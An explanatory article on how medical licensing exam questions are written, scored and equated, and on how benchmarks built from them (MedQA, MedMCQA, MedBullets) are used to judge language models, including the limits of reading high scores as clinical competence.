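# Medical licensing examinations as benchmarks for AI: question difficulty, single best answers and clinical realism

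## What is a medical licensing examination, and how did its questions become tests for AI?

A medical licensing examination is a test that people must pass before they can legally practice medicine. In many countries it consists largely of multiple-choice questions, often about an imagined patient. Since about 2020, computer scientists have gathered questions of this kind into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for scoring and comparing AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt. The strongest of them now answer nearly all the questions correctly. Many benchmark questions did not go through an exam board's process for making questions, so knowing how that process works and which questions went through it helps readers judge what such a score means.

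### What the exams decide

In the United States, the exam is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a joint program of the Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) that began in 1992. State boards issue the licenses, and every board that licenses doctors with an MD requires them to pass the exam, according to *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009).

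*Promoting equity on licensing exams* outlines the exam's three parts, called Steps. Step 1 is about applying basic science to medicine. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) covers what a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers what a doctor needs to work alone. Step 3 takes two days, while the others take one, and includes computer simulations of cases as well as multiple-choice questions. Candidates get a three-digit score on Step 2 CK and Step 3. Step 1 has been pass/fail since January 26, 2022, according to USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring*.

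German medical students take two written state examinations during a six-year course, the M1 after the second year and the M2 after the fifth. The license requires both, along with oral and practical examinations. Every written question has five options and one best answer, and in the M2 several questions in a row often concern the same patient. According to *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), each exam takes place twice a year and is taken about 10,000 times annually.

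### The parts of an item

Exam writers use the word "item" for one question together with its case description, answer options and recorded answer. Here is an invented one:

> A 24-year-old woman comes to the clinic because of a 2-day history of burning on urination. She also urinates more often than usual. She has had no fever, flank pain or vaginal discharge, and she is not pregnant. Her temperature is 36.8°C (98.2°F). A urine test is positive for nitrites and leukocyte esterase. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
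>
> A. Acute cystitis
> B. Acute pyelonephritis
> C. Chlamydial urethritis
> D. Interstitial cystitis
> E. Vulvovaginal candidiasis

The short case at the start is the vignette, and the final sentence before the options is the lead-in. Option A, a bladder infection, is the key, the option the exam board records as correct. The other four are distractors, wrong options that should look plausible to someone who does not know the subject well.

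The distractors here are plausible. Chlamydia can also cause burning and put white blood cells into the urine, which leukocyte esterase indicates, but it does not usually produce nitrites. Pyelonephritis, a kidney infection, would normally bring fever or flank pain. A doctor could not rule out either from these few lines, but the item is acceptable because it asks only for the most likely diagnosis. In its guide for item writers, NBME (2021) explains that a distractor may be partly right, so long as experts can place all the options on a single scale from least to most likely and agree on the most likely one. This is called a single-best-answer item, and it is the only format NBME still uses. NBME has retired its true-false formats, in which candidates marked every option that was true and too often had to guess how true a statement had to be for the writer to count it.

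The guide also includes a "cover-the-options" rule, under which a candidate should usually be able to answer from the vignette and lead-in with the options hidden. An item that opens with "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" fails this test. If its options deal with inheritance, sex, symptoms and treatment, they can't be ranked on a single scale.

### From draft to scored question

The 2009 article on USMLE test content gives the fullest public account of how an exam question is developed. Its figures may have changed since, but NBME (2026) describes the same sequence of steps, with more than 400 outside experts taking part.

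The committee in charge of each Step first looks for topics with too few items. Separate committees of doctors and medical teachers then receive writing assignments based on these gaps. Each member attends a workshop of several days on item writing, then writes about 50 items a year. NBME's editors check the drafts for flaws that make an item hard for reasons unrelated to medicine or give the answer away to candidates who are merely good at tests. The writing committee then meets for three days. Each author reads the items aloud, and the group accepts, rewrites or deletes them. It typically accepts 90% or more.

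An accepted item does not count toward anyone's result yet. NBME places it, unmarked, among the scored questions of a real exam, and at least 200 candidates answer it without knowing that it is on trial. From their answers NBME's statisticians calculate two figures. The item's facility is the share of candidates who answer correctly. Its discrimination is how sharply it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones, and a simple measure compares the two halves of the group when ranked by total score:

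discrimination = facility in the top half − facility in the bottom half

In 2009, a question generally had to be answered correctly by more than 30% and less than 97% of candidates. It also needed positive discrimination, meaning that stronger candidates were more likely to get it right. *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* adds that most of the weaker half of candidates should miss a good question. This can only be an ideal, because if 95% of all candidates answer a question correctly, at least 90% of the weaker half must do so too. The official exams can therefore include very easy questions, provided that the few candidates who miss them tend to be weaker.

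Another committee reviews the item and its statistics and decides whether it can count toward scores. If the committee wants even a minor change of wording, the item goes back for a new trial. Committees review items in use every three years to catch any that are outdated. Staff assemble the approved items into many versions of the exam, called forms, which follow the same plan of topics and are similarly difficult.

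How much candidates can help to remove bad questions depends on the exam. The National Board of Osteopathic Medical Examiners (NBOME) produces COMLEX, the licensing exam for osteopathic physicians in the United States. According to its *How COMLEX Items are Developed*, NBOME invites candidates to comment on any question that makes no sense to them and uses the comments in deciding whether to score it in future. *The European Certificate in Medical Genetics and Genomics (ECMGG)*, which covers a specialist qualification rather than a license, describes how examiners review poorly performing questions after a sitting, drop those with a clear fault and calculate everyone's marks without them. If a USMLE candidate disputes a result, a recheck only recalculates the score and doesn't review the questions, according to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*. No recheck has yet changed a score.

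### The pass mark

To pass the USMLE, candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the questions correctly, regardless of how many others pass. The exact percentage differs between Steps and between forms of the exam because it depends on judgments about how hard the questions are.

The Angoff method, which the European genetics examiners use, turns such judgments into a number. Each expert imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the probability that this person would answer each item correctly. The average of all the estimates is the pass mark. If an exam had three items with average estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the borderline candidate would be expected to get 1.8 of the 3 right, so the pass mark would be 60%. Harder items get lower estimates, which lowers the pass mark.

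The USMLE's panels work similarly. Physicians and educators, most of whom have never written questions for the exam, estimate how a minimally proficient candidate would do on questions from past exams. They then see how real candidates did, revise their idea of minimal proficiency and judge a new set of questions. The program's governing committee considers the panels' results alongside surveys of licensing boards, teachers and examinees, trends in performance and the precision of the scores. Such a review led the committee to raise the Step 2 CK pass mark from 214 to 218, as announced in USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025).

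Other countries have different passing rules. South Korea passes anyone who scores at least 60%, however hard that year's questions are. *Three controversies over item disclosure in medical licensure examinations* criticizes this rule because a hard exam fails people who would have passed an easy one. In Japan, candidates need at least 80% on a set of essential questions, and they fail automatically if they pick certain "forbidden" options (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *KokushiMD-10*).

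AI researchers often quote 60% as the human passing score on the USMLE and compare models with it. The figure is a fair summary for the official forms, but only a rough guide for other collections of questions, because nobody has set a passing standard for them.

### Where the benchmark questions came from

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, the best known of these collections, which draws on material from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Reported MedQA scores nearly always refer to the American part, which has 12,723 questions. Jin and colleagues divided these at random into 10,178 for training models, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for the final test. To stay within fair-use law, they also deleted one wrong answer from each question, leaving four options, so blind guessing earns 25% rather than the 20% expected with five.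 A five-option version also exists, and scores on the two are not interchangeable.

Accounts conflict about where MedQA's American questions came from. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, trace them to the NBME, and Liu and colleagues count MedQA among the datasets developed from national licensing exams. Jin and colleagues write in their main text that they used both real exams and mock tests, but their appendix lists only the websites Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio as sources for the American questions. All three sell or provide study material to students preparing for the USMLE. The Taiwanese questions came from exam papers downloaded from the government's examination site, which would explain the mention of real exams.

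The appendix should settle the matter, because it is the most specific evidence and comes from the people who collected the questions. The American part of MedQA is preparation material in the style of the USMLE. The study sites may have included some official questions, but none of the sites belongs to the exam board. The questions therefore came without official item statistics, and there is no reason to think they went through NBME's trials, though the companies may have done their own checks.

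*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) presents a larger dataset of 193,155 questions connected with two Indian entrance exams, AIIMS PG and NEET PG. These exams are further from licensing, since they select graduates who already hold a medical degree for specialist training. The 182,822 training questions come from mock exams and online test series. The 4,183 development questions come from NEET PG and the 6,150 test questions from AIIMS PG, so here the questions used for scoring are official ones. The answers to the test set are not public, so researchers often report results on the development set. Most of the questions are a single line long, about 13 words on average, and ask for a fact without presenting a patient. *MedMCQA* gives no facility or discrimination for individual questions, and its only measure of human performance is that top candidates average about 90% on these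 exams.

MedBullets is a small, more recent set of 308 questions in the style of Steps 2 and 3, which Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) put together for *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*. Each question comes with an explanation of the right and wrong options. Chen and colleagues found the questions through links that the study site Medbullets posted on X between April 2022 and December 2023. MedQA drew on the same site, but the two sets have no questions in common. These questions, too, are preparation material without official statistics. Chen and colleagues judge them comparable in difficulty to the real Steps 2 and 3 but did not measure this on candidates.

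By 2025 models were doing so well on licensing-style questions that researchers wanted something harder. In *MedXpertQA*, Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) compiled 4,460 questions from 17 specialties, some with images and patient records. *MedLA* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning system that used the set, describes the questions as derived from specialist board exams and case studies, a level above the general license. Zuo and colleagues rewrote the questions so that models would be less likely to have seen them in training, then had experts review the results in several rounds. Official figures for the source questions' facility and discrimination would not carry over to the new versions, because those figures depend on the wording that candidates saw. The USMLE committees send reworded items back for trial for the same reason.

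Few AI studies use official exam questions with official statistics. Cirkel and colleagues obtained 7,485 German questions, along with the share of students who answered each one correctly, by working directly with the institute responsible for the exams.

### The rise in scores

When MedQA appeared in 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried answered 36.7% of the American questions correctly, not much better than guessing. The system searched medical textbooks for relevant passages and used a language model to choose an option.

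Claims that a model had reached a passing score began in 2022 with Med-PaLM, a medical language model from Google, and reached the general public a few months later through ChatGPT. In February 2023, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* that it performed at or near the passing threshold on all three Steps without any special training in medicine. Another study published that month, *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, found that its score depended on the source of the questions. ChatGPT got 64% and 58% right on free official sample questions from NBME for Steps 1 and 2, but only 44% and 42% on questions from AMBOSS, one of the exam-preparation sites MedQA drew on. Each set had only about a hundred questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the 20-point gap on Step 1 is too large to attribute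 to chance.

Newer models soon passed comfortably. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, scored 54.7% on the four-option version of MedQA, and its successor GPT-4 scored 78.6%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering raised its score to 82.6%.

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models on MedQA's full 1,273-question test set (*From Small to Large*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, both scored 94.7%, and the lowest score was 67.5%. On the official German questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3% on the M1 and 98.4% on the M2. A model that scores 94.7% on MedQA misses about 67 questions, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

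## Why are exam questions used to judge medical AI?

Exam questions are the easiest medical test to give a language model. They already exist in large numbers, a computer can mark them, and the scores can be compared with doctors' scores. But concluding from a high score that a model would be any good at medicine requires a further argument, which works fairly well for people and much less well for software.

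### The practical advantages

Exam questions save the most work in marking. Qiao Jin, a medical AI researcher, points out that multiple-choice questions have a fixed set of answers, so a program can calculate a model's accuracy without help from clinicians.

Free-text answers take much more work to grade. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) presents a suite of 37 medical benchmarks, 13 of which require a model to write something, such as a clinical note or a reply to a patient. To check the grading method, 20 practicing clinicians rated 56 such texts for accuracy, completeness and clarity. They agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Experts resolve their disagreements about an exam question before it is used, and the answer key records their decision.

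An exam board or a study company has already written the cases, answer options and answer key, so researchers who use exam questions don't have to write any medical content themselves. The questions also range from basic science to patient care in many specialties, so researchers can test a model on a good deal of medicine with a single download.

Exam questions also allow AI to be compared with people. *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* calls the exams "practical benchmarks" whose results researchers can compare with those of healthcare students. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* gathers 41 studies of this kind. The comparison is less exact for a collection such as MedQA, which has no pass mark of its own, but anyone can understand a result like "it passed the medical boards".

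Finally, exam questions describe imaginary patients, so they raise no privacy concerns. Hospitals are often reluctant to share real records, and MedHELM's developers have kept 14 of their datasets private, partly for this reason and partly to keep them out of models' training data. To get a score on those datasets, researchers have to submit a model for the developers to run. Testing one model on the whole suite cost an estimated $805 to $1,850, which the MedHELM paper describes as potentially prohibitive for groups with few resources. MedQA's test questions, by contrast, are short, and anyone can download them.

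### How common the practice is

Two figures often come up in discussions of how much the field relies on exams. Both are less precise than they look.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) report in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that, of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models, 60% tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams and 40% used real hospital data. According to their appendix, they searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for open-access articles from the previous five years, found 361 and kept the 100 with the most citations. They then sorted these into papers that used hospital data and papers that used a "constructed benchmark", which also includes case descriptions written by experts and conversations with simulated patients. The share that used exam questions may therefore be lower than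 60%.

The MedHELM paper states that 64% of evaluations prioritize licensing exams and diagnostic tasks, and that only 5% use real patient records. Both numbers come from a systematic review that Bedi and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, covering 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. The review has no 64% category. It reports that 44.5% of the studies assessed medical knowledge, for example with licensing questions, and that 19.5% assessed diagnosis. These add up to 64%, but a study could belong to both groups and be counted twice. The share of studies that assessed either one is therefore between 44.5% and 64%, and exam questions account for only part of it.

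Other reviews report similar results. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* found that 53 of 142 studies (37%) relied on test questions alone, while 56% relied on the judgment of medical professionals. Roughly a third to a half of studies seem to use exam-style questions.

Estimates of how many evaluations use real patient data vary much more, from the 5% in *JAMA* to the 40% that Alaa and colleagues found. The samples differ because the *JAMA* review included every eligible study from about two years, while Alaa and colleagues took highly cited papers from five years. The specialty matters too. In ophthalmology, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that 24% of 187 studies used data from real patients, and that another 26% did not describe their data well enough to tell. In all these counts, most evaluations did not use real patient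 data.

### A perfect score as publicity

Exam scores are also useful for publicity. OpenEvidence is an American company whose search tool answers doctors' medical questions. In July 2023, it announced that its system was the first AI to score above 90% on the USMLE, and stressed that single-point differences on the exam were "highly impactful" (OpenEvidence, 2023). According to *OpenEvidence's gen AI bests ChatGPT, Med-PaLM 2 on US medical licensing exam* (Roger, 2023), the test was the official 2022 sample exam. On its website, OpenEvidence claimed 31% fewer errors than Google's Med-PaLM 2. The company gave Med-PaLM 2's score as 86%, so the claim amounts to about 10 wrong answers in a hundred instead of 14.

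OpenEvidence (2025) declared its newest system "the first AI in history to score a perfect 100%" on the USMLE. The company linked to an explanation of every answer on what it called an official exam, but its announcement gave neither the year of the exam nor the number of questions. The number of questions matters because a model that gets 97% of such questions right in the long run still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on a set of 100. On a set of 300, a model would need to be right about 99% of the time to have the same chance.

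OpenEvidence presented the result mainly as good news for students, who could learn from the explanations, and did not claim that its system was fit to practice medicine. But the same announcement mentioned that over 40% of American physicians use its platform to support clinical decisions, and readers could easily connect the score with clinical use. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reported the score as "raising the bar" for how well AI interprets medical information.

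### From passing the exam to being competent

People who treat an exam pass as a sign of clinical competence rely on several premises, mostly without stating them:

1. The test-taker had not seen the questions before.
2. The test-taker answered correctly by knowing medicine, rather than by spotting clues in how the questions were written.
3. The questions are a fair sample of the knowledge that medical practice requires.
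4. The test-taker can use that knowledge with real patients.
5. Someone has checked the necessary skills that a written exam leaves out.
6. Among earlier test-takers, higher scores went with better care, and this test-taker is like them in the ways that matter.

If all six conditions hold, a pass is good evidence of competence. They hold reasonably well for doctors, partly because no country relies on the written paper alone. German candidates also take oral and practical exams, and new American doctors treat patients under supervision before they work independently. A supervisor may notice if someone remembers facts well but can't examine an abdomen.

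Researchers have tested whether exam scores predict how doctors later perform. In 2014, Norcini and colleagues found that, among doctors who had trained abroad and then worked in the United States, those with lower USMLE scores had higher death rates among their patients about a decade later. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* describes this as the only study until then to link exam performance to patient outcomes, and says Norcini and colleagues implied a causal link without discussing causation directly. The British study found that doctors who did badly in two postgraduate exams were more likely to face professional sanctions.

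Norcini and a partly different team studied the question again, using 196,881 hospitalizations in Pennsylvania. They reported that each additional standard deviation in a doctor's average USMLE score was associated with 5.5% lower odds that a patient would die in the hospital. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread. An average doctor who scored one standard deviation higher would overtake roughly a third of the others.) Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalyzed the data with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. Their sample had 150,907 patients with one of five common serious conditions, such as pneumonia or stroke, treated by 1,744 doctors. They found almost the same result, with 6% lower odds of death per standard deviation (95% confidence interval 1% to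 11%).

This is a small effect. About 27 in every 1,000 of these patients died, and 6% lower odds would bring that down to about 25. Differences between doctors accounted for only 5% of the variation in mortality, while differences between hospitals accounted for 12%. The study also can't show that knowing more medicine caused the better results, since Abulela and colleagues had no data on factors such as staffing levels or doctors' years in practice. In the same analysis, patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying, a bigger difference than the one associated with a standard deviation in exam score. Doctors who never passed are missing from the data, which probably makes the link with scores look weaker than it is. Both Pennsylvania studies involved researchers from NBME, which helps run the exam.

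A larger study looked at the specialist certification exam in internal medicine, which doctors take after the license. The study followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospitalizations of patients on Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for older people, according to ABIM's *Certification exam scores for new doctors are associated with fewer deaths*. Patients whose doctor had scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients whose doctor had scored in the bottom quarter. The milestone ratings that doctors receive during their training, which are based on watching them at work, showed no such association. ABIM runs this exam, so it too has an interest in the result.

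Human doctors' exam scores are only weakly related to how their patients fare, and licensing boards have never had to rely on those scores alone.

### Where the argument fails for a model

Unlike a doctor, a model that answers 95% of MedQA questions correctly has had no supervised training on a ward and has passed no practical exam. Researchers can test its other skills, but they can't predict the results from its MedQA score.

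The outcome studies don't establish that a model's exam score predicts how its patients will fare, because every test-taker in them was a licensed human doctor. Doctors' scores probably reflect diligence and good training as well as knowledge, and those qualities would help patients even without an exam. Alaa and colleagues compare medical exams to the SAT, which is only a proxy for how a student will do in college, and see no compelling reason to assume that medical exams are the same kind of proxy for models. The 6% lower odds of patient death associated with each standard deviation in doctors' scores therefore can't be extrapolated to a model that scores far above the average doctor.

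The first two premises are uncertain. Exam boards keep their live questions confidential, but benchmark questions are on public websites, so a model may have been trained on them, a problem researchers call contamination. A model may also use patterns in the wording of the options that have little to do with medicine.

The third premise, about sampling, is safe to assume for students but not for models, even though both answer the same questions. A sample of questions supports a conclusion about the rest of medicine only if a test-taker who knows the sampled material is likely to know the rest too. A student who can choose the right drug for heart failure has almost certainly also learned to recognize a patient who is struggling to breathe, because the same education covers both. A model, however, can be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find easier.

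The fourth premise, that knowledge carries over to real patients, is an empirical question. When Alaa and colleagues tested it on older models using hospital records, the results were discouraging. The premise is also more complicated for AI, because the model usually advises a person who then decides what to do. AIhub's *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) lists assumptions about human behavior among the reasons benchmark results may not carry over to real use.

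A model could fail to satisfy several of these premises and still be very good at medicine, but its exam score would not be evidence of that.

### Content, criterion and construct validity

Psychologists have worried about what tests measure for much longer than computer scientists have, and Alaa and colleagues borrow three concepts from psychology. Their running example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire that measures the severity of depression.

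Content validity is the degree to which a test covers its subject. A 1982 review of a depression questionnaire found that it covered six of the nine official diagnostic criteria for depression, only partly covered changes in sleep and eating, and left out agitation. A medical benchmark with hundreds of questions on diagnosis and hardly any on treatment would have the same kind of gap.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts some outside measure. For the inventory, that measure could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis made at about the same time, or a suicide attempt years later. The studies of USMLE scores and patient deaths are attempts to establish criterion validity. An equivalent study for MedQA would check whether models that do well on it also diagnose actual patients accurately.

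Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability or trait it is said to measure. It is the hardest kind of validity to establish, because nobody can measure a trait such as depression directly, the way a thermometer measures temperature. Researchers have to check that scores on a depression inventory rise and fall with other measures of depression and have little to do with unrelated traits. If a benchmark is supposed to measure diagnostic reasoning, models that reason better about diagnoses should score higher on it. If a model can gain ten points by learning that the longest option is usually right, the benchmark is partly measuring something else.

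Following the psychologist Samuel Messick, many specialists now treat content and criterion validity as kinds of evidence for construct validity. On this view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a test's scores rather than to the test itself. A high MedQA score may well justify the modest claim that a model can recall a lot of medicine, but the claim that it reasons like a physician needs much more support.

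### Should researchers drop exam benchmarks?

"It's time to bench the medical exam benchmark", by Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer (*NEJM AI*, February 2025), argued against using exam questions to judge medical AI. In the summary given by Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, exam questions can't measure clinical ability because they leave out the complexity of real cases. The questions also can't assess the many other jobs that hospitals want models to do, such as summarizing a conversation with a patient. And because they draw on what physicians know, they neglect what nurses and other staff know.

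Critics of exam benchmarks worry mainly about the consequences of using them. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that much of the optimism about medical AI was "anchored to these medical exam test benchmarks" and was now leading people to try the systems on real patients. Raji thinks researchers chose exams because they were the "lowest hanging fruit", and would rather they built tests from records of how hospital staff use the models. Raji also said that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how well doctors perform in practice. That goes too far, given the studies of patient deaths, but the case against using these questions to judge AI doesn't depend on it.

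One argument for keeping exams is that they are a cheap first screen. A high score may prove little, but a model that doesn't know the usual treatment for a common disease is unlikely to be much use in a clinic, and an exam can reveal this for a few dollars, before a hospital trial. Alaa and colleagues argue that benchmarks in general will probably remain the easiest way to compare new models, because most researchers can't embed a model in a health system and study its effects. They propose that hospitals check each benchmark against their own records, without releasing the records, and report the results.

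The screening argument only works if people would act on a bad result. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks whether anyone would have treated a poor USMLE score for OpenEvidence's system as a weakness to fix, or whether they would have dismissed the exam as unlike real medicine. If a company would have dismissed a low score for that reason, it should not advertise a high one.

Exam questions are also only useful for screening if some models fail them. All fourteen models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test scored above 60% on MedQA, so it would screen out few models like these. Exam questions can still screen out small models, which some hospitals may prefer because they can run them on their own computers and keep patient data in the building. When MedHELM's developers tested three small models on MedBullets, the scores ranged from 19% to 41%.

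Dropping exams would not guarantee better tests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) examines 56 medical benchmarks and reports a widespread "profound disconnect from clinical practice" and unaddressed risks of contamination. MedHELM still includes MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets among its 37 benchmarks.

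## How is a question's difficulty measured, and how much does it vary?

Exam boards measure a question's difficulty by the share of candidates who answer it correctly. This share varies widely between questions on the same exam, so boards adjust candidates' scores when one set of questions is easier or harder than another. Most AI benchmarks lack the data for such an adjustment, so a model's score depends partly on which questions its testers used.

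### Facility

A question's facility is the share of test-takers who answer it correctly, so easier questions have higher facility. NBME's *Content Area Item Analysis Summary Report* lists this figure as the "p-value", which is unrelated to the p-values used in hypothesis testing.

NBME's *Subject Examination Item Analysis Report* (2024), a sample report for medical schools, lists 100 questions from a clinical exam and the share of a national comparison group that answered each one correctly. That share averages about 75% and ranges from 40% for the hardest question to 95% for the easiest. Topic is a poor guide to difficulty. For two questions about diagnosing shock, the shares are 40% and 72%, and for two about hospice care, they are 45% and 87%.

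Difficulty can vary even more widely. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, used questions from PANCE, the certifying exam for American physician assistants. The questions' difficulty had been estimated with item response theory, a family of statistical models explained in a later section. The paper's figures imply that a candidate with a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty would have about a 95% chance on the easiest question and a 7% chance on the hardest.

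Facility depends on the candidates as well as the question. The figures that NBME has released for old USMLE questions come from students at accredited American and Canadian medical schools who were taking the exam for the first time. Experienced specialists would produce different figures. Measured facility is also only an estimate. If 75% of all candidates would get a question right, the figure from a trial with 200 candidates could easily be anywhere between 69% and 81%.

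### Why boards need real candidates

Trying out questions on candidates takes time and money, and it exposes questions that the board wants to keep secret. *Predicting Item Survival for Multiple Choice Questions in a High-Stakes Medical Exam*, by Yaneva, Ha and colleagues, describes finding questions that separate strong from weak students as one of the most resource-intensive problems in the testing industry. If software could judge difficulty from the text, boards would need fewer trials, and benchmark makers could rate their questions' difficulty without any candidates.

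Automated methods can't yet predict a question's difficulty well. In 2024 NBME released 667 retired USMLE questions and invited researchers to predict their difficulty. Seventeen teams took part. According to Yaneva, North and colleagues (2024), in *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty*, the best entry had a typical error of 0.299 on NBME's difficulty scale. Predicting the average difficulty for every question gave an error of 0.311.

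Large language models have improved on this. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), Xiong, Walker and Jiang asked several models which of two questions candidates would find harder, and combined many of these comparisons with the models' own attempts at the questions. The resulting order had a correlation of 0.45 with the real order of difficulty, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The best entry in the NBME competition had reached 0.25. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the combined method by simply rating each question. This level of accuracy may help a board plan its trials, but it would leave many questions in the wrong place.

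One reason for the poor results is that NBME's editors remove much of what makes a question look hard, such as convoluted wording and irrelevant detail. Xiong and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5 hundreds of questions with their measured difficulty and asked it to work out what the hard ones had in common. In its analysis, questions tended to be easier when every clue pointed the same way, and harder when they had misleading clues or several options that competed with the correct answer. One easy question describes a man who snores and is drowsy during the day, names obstructive sleep apnea and asks which finding would support that diagnosis. The answer is obesity. Claude did not treat the length of the case, the number of options or the presence of an image as a major cause of difficulty. These are hypotheses more than findings, because models given the resulting guidelines did not consistently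 rank new questions any better.

### Equating

Even carefully assembled forms of an exam are never exactly equal in difficulty. Boards correct for this by equating, which USMLE describes as adjusting scores for the difficulty of the questions so that everyone has to meet the same passing standard.

If one group averages 75% on form A and an equally able group averages 72% on form B, form B is 3 points harder. In the simplest kind of equating, 57% on B then counts the same as 60% on A. In practice the groups may differ in ability, which boards can check by putting some of the same questions on both forms. If the second group also does worse on the shared questions, its lower average partly reflects weaker candidates, and the board makes a smaller adjustment.

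The adjustments can be small because boards also choose questions to make the forms similar in difficulty. The Sheriff of Sodium's *How is the three-digit USMLE score calculated?* (2020), a blog post, cites a study of a physician licensing exam with about 320 questions. Average scores on its forms ranged only from 73.4% to 74.8%. The blogger infers that the exam was Step 2 CK, which has about that many questions.

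Benchmark makers usually skip equating. MedQA and MedBullets have no official figures for the share of candidates who answer each question correctly, and nobody has given both sets to the same group of candidates. Researchers also change the difficulty when they remove a wrong option or leave out questions with images. Differences between question sets can be large. In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, ChatGPT's Step 1 scores on official and AMBOSS questions differed by 20 points, more than ten times the gap between the forms of the licensing exam.

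### Did ChatGPT pass?

In early 2023, news reports said that ChatGPT had passed the USMLE. Five NBME researchers (Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) point out in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, published in *Academic Medicine*, that none of the AI systems in these reports had taken the actual exam, because outside researchers have no access to it. The evidence came from MedQA and sample questions on the USMLE website.

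MedQA can't support the claim, because its questions may be easier or harder than those on a real form. The sample questions are better evidence because all of them once appeared on real exams, but each set is much smaller than a real form. The Step 1 set has 120 questions, compared with about 280 on a form. The Step 2 CK set has 120, compared with about 318, and the Step 3 set has 137, compared with about 503. NBME also controls the overall difficulty of the sample sets less strictly than that of real forms. In NBME's own data, the Step 1 and Step 2 CK samples were about as hard as real forms, but the Step 3 sample was notably easier.

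Yaneva and colleagues asked ChatGPT each sample question three times. It scored 61–64% on Step 1, 68–72% on Step 2 CK and 58–64% on Step 3, and it answered a fifth of the questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. They concluded that the Step 1 and Step 2 CK results were consistent with passing. They thought at least two of the three attempts would probably have fallen below 60% on a real Step 3 form. Nobody had tested ChatGPT on the computer simulations that also count toward the Step 3 score.

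ChatGPT's scores also depended on how unclear answers were counted. Kung and colleagues, whose paper prompted many of the headlines, reported one set of results that left out questions to which ChatGPT gave no clear answer. If those responses are marked wrong, as the USMLE marks missing answers, ChatGPT's Step 1 score falls from 55.1% to 36.1%, and its scores on all three Steps are below 60%.

These results are now out of date. A model that answers about 95% of licensing-style questions correctly scores some 35 points above the usual pass mark. That margin is larger than any plausible difference in difficulty between exam forms, so the model would almost certainly pass the multiple-choice part of the exam. Differences in difficulty still matter when people compare models with one another, because a few points can change the ranking.

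### How the mix of questions changes a score

Imagine two models that both answer 98% of easy questions correctly. Model A also gets 70% of hard questions right, while Model B gets only 50%. On a test with 80 easy and 20 hard questions, the expected scores are:

Model A: 80 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.70 = 92.4

Model B: 80 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.50 = 88.4

Other mixes give different results for the same two models:

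| Easy questions | Hard questions | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 84.0% | 74.0% | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 92.4% | 88.4% | 4 |
| 95 | 5 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 1 |

The gap is always 20 points times the share of hard questions. A reader who saw only Model A's score on the first test and Model B's on the second would think B was better, by 88.4% to 84%.

On the last test, both models score above 95%, and a real difference in ability has shrunk to one point. This is a ceiling effect, the loss of information when most test-takers score near the maximum. Baylor College of Medicine advises in its exam guidance that questions answered correctly by more than 80% or fewer than 30% of test-takers add very little to an exam's reliability. A teacher may still want an easy question about something every doctor must know, but it will do little to rank the class.

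### How hard the benchmarks are for current models

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers, and added two more to check their conclusions about size. Every model received the same instructions and the same 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, MedBullets and PubMedQA. PubMedQA questions require a yes, no or maybe answer to a research question, based on the summary of a medical study. The models also had to answer without seeing the options, which lowered every score sharply, and to reconstruct questions from the options alone.

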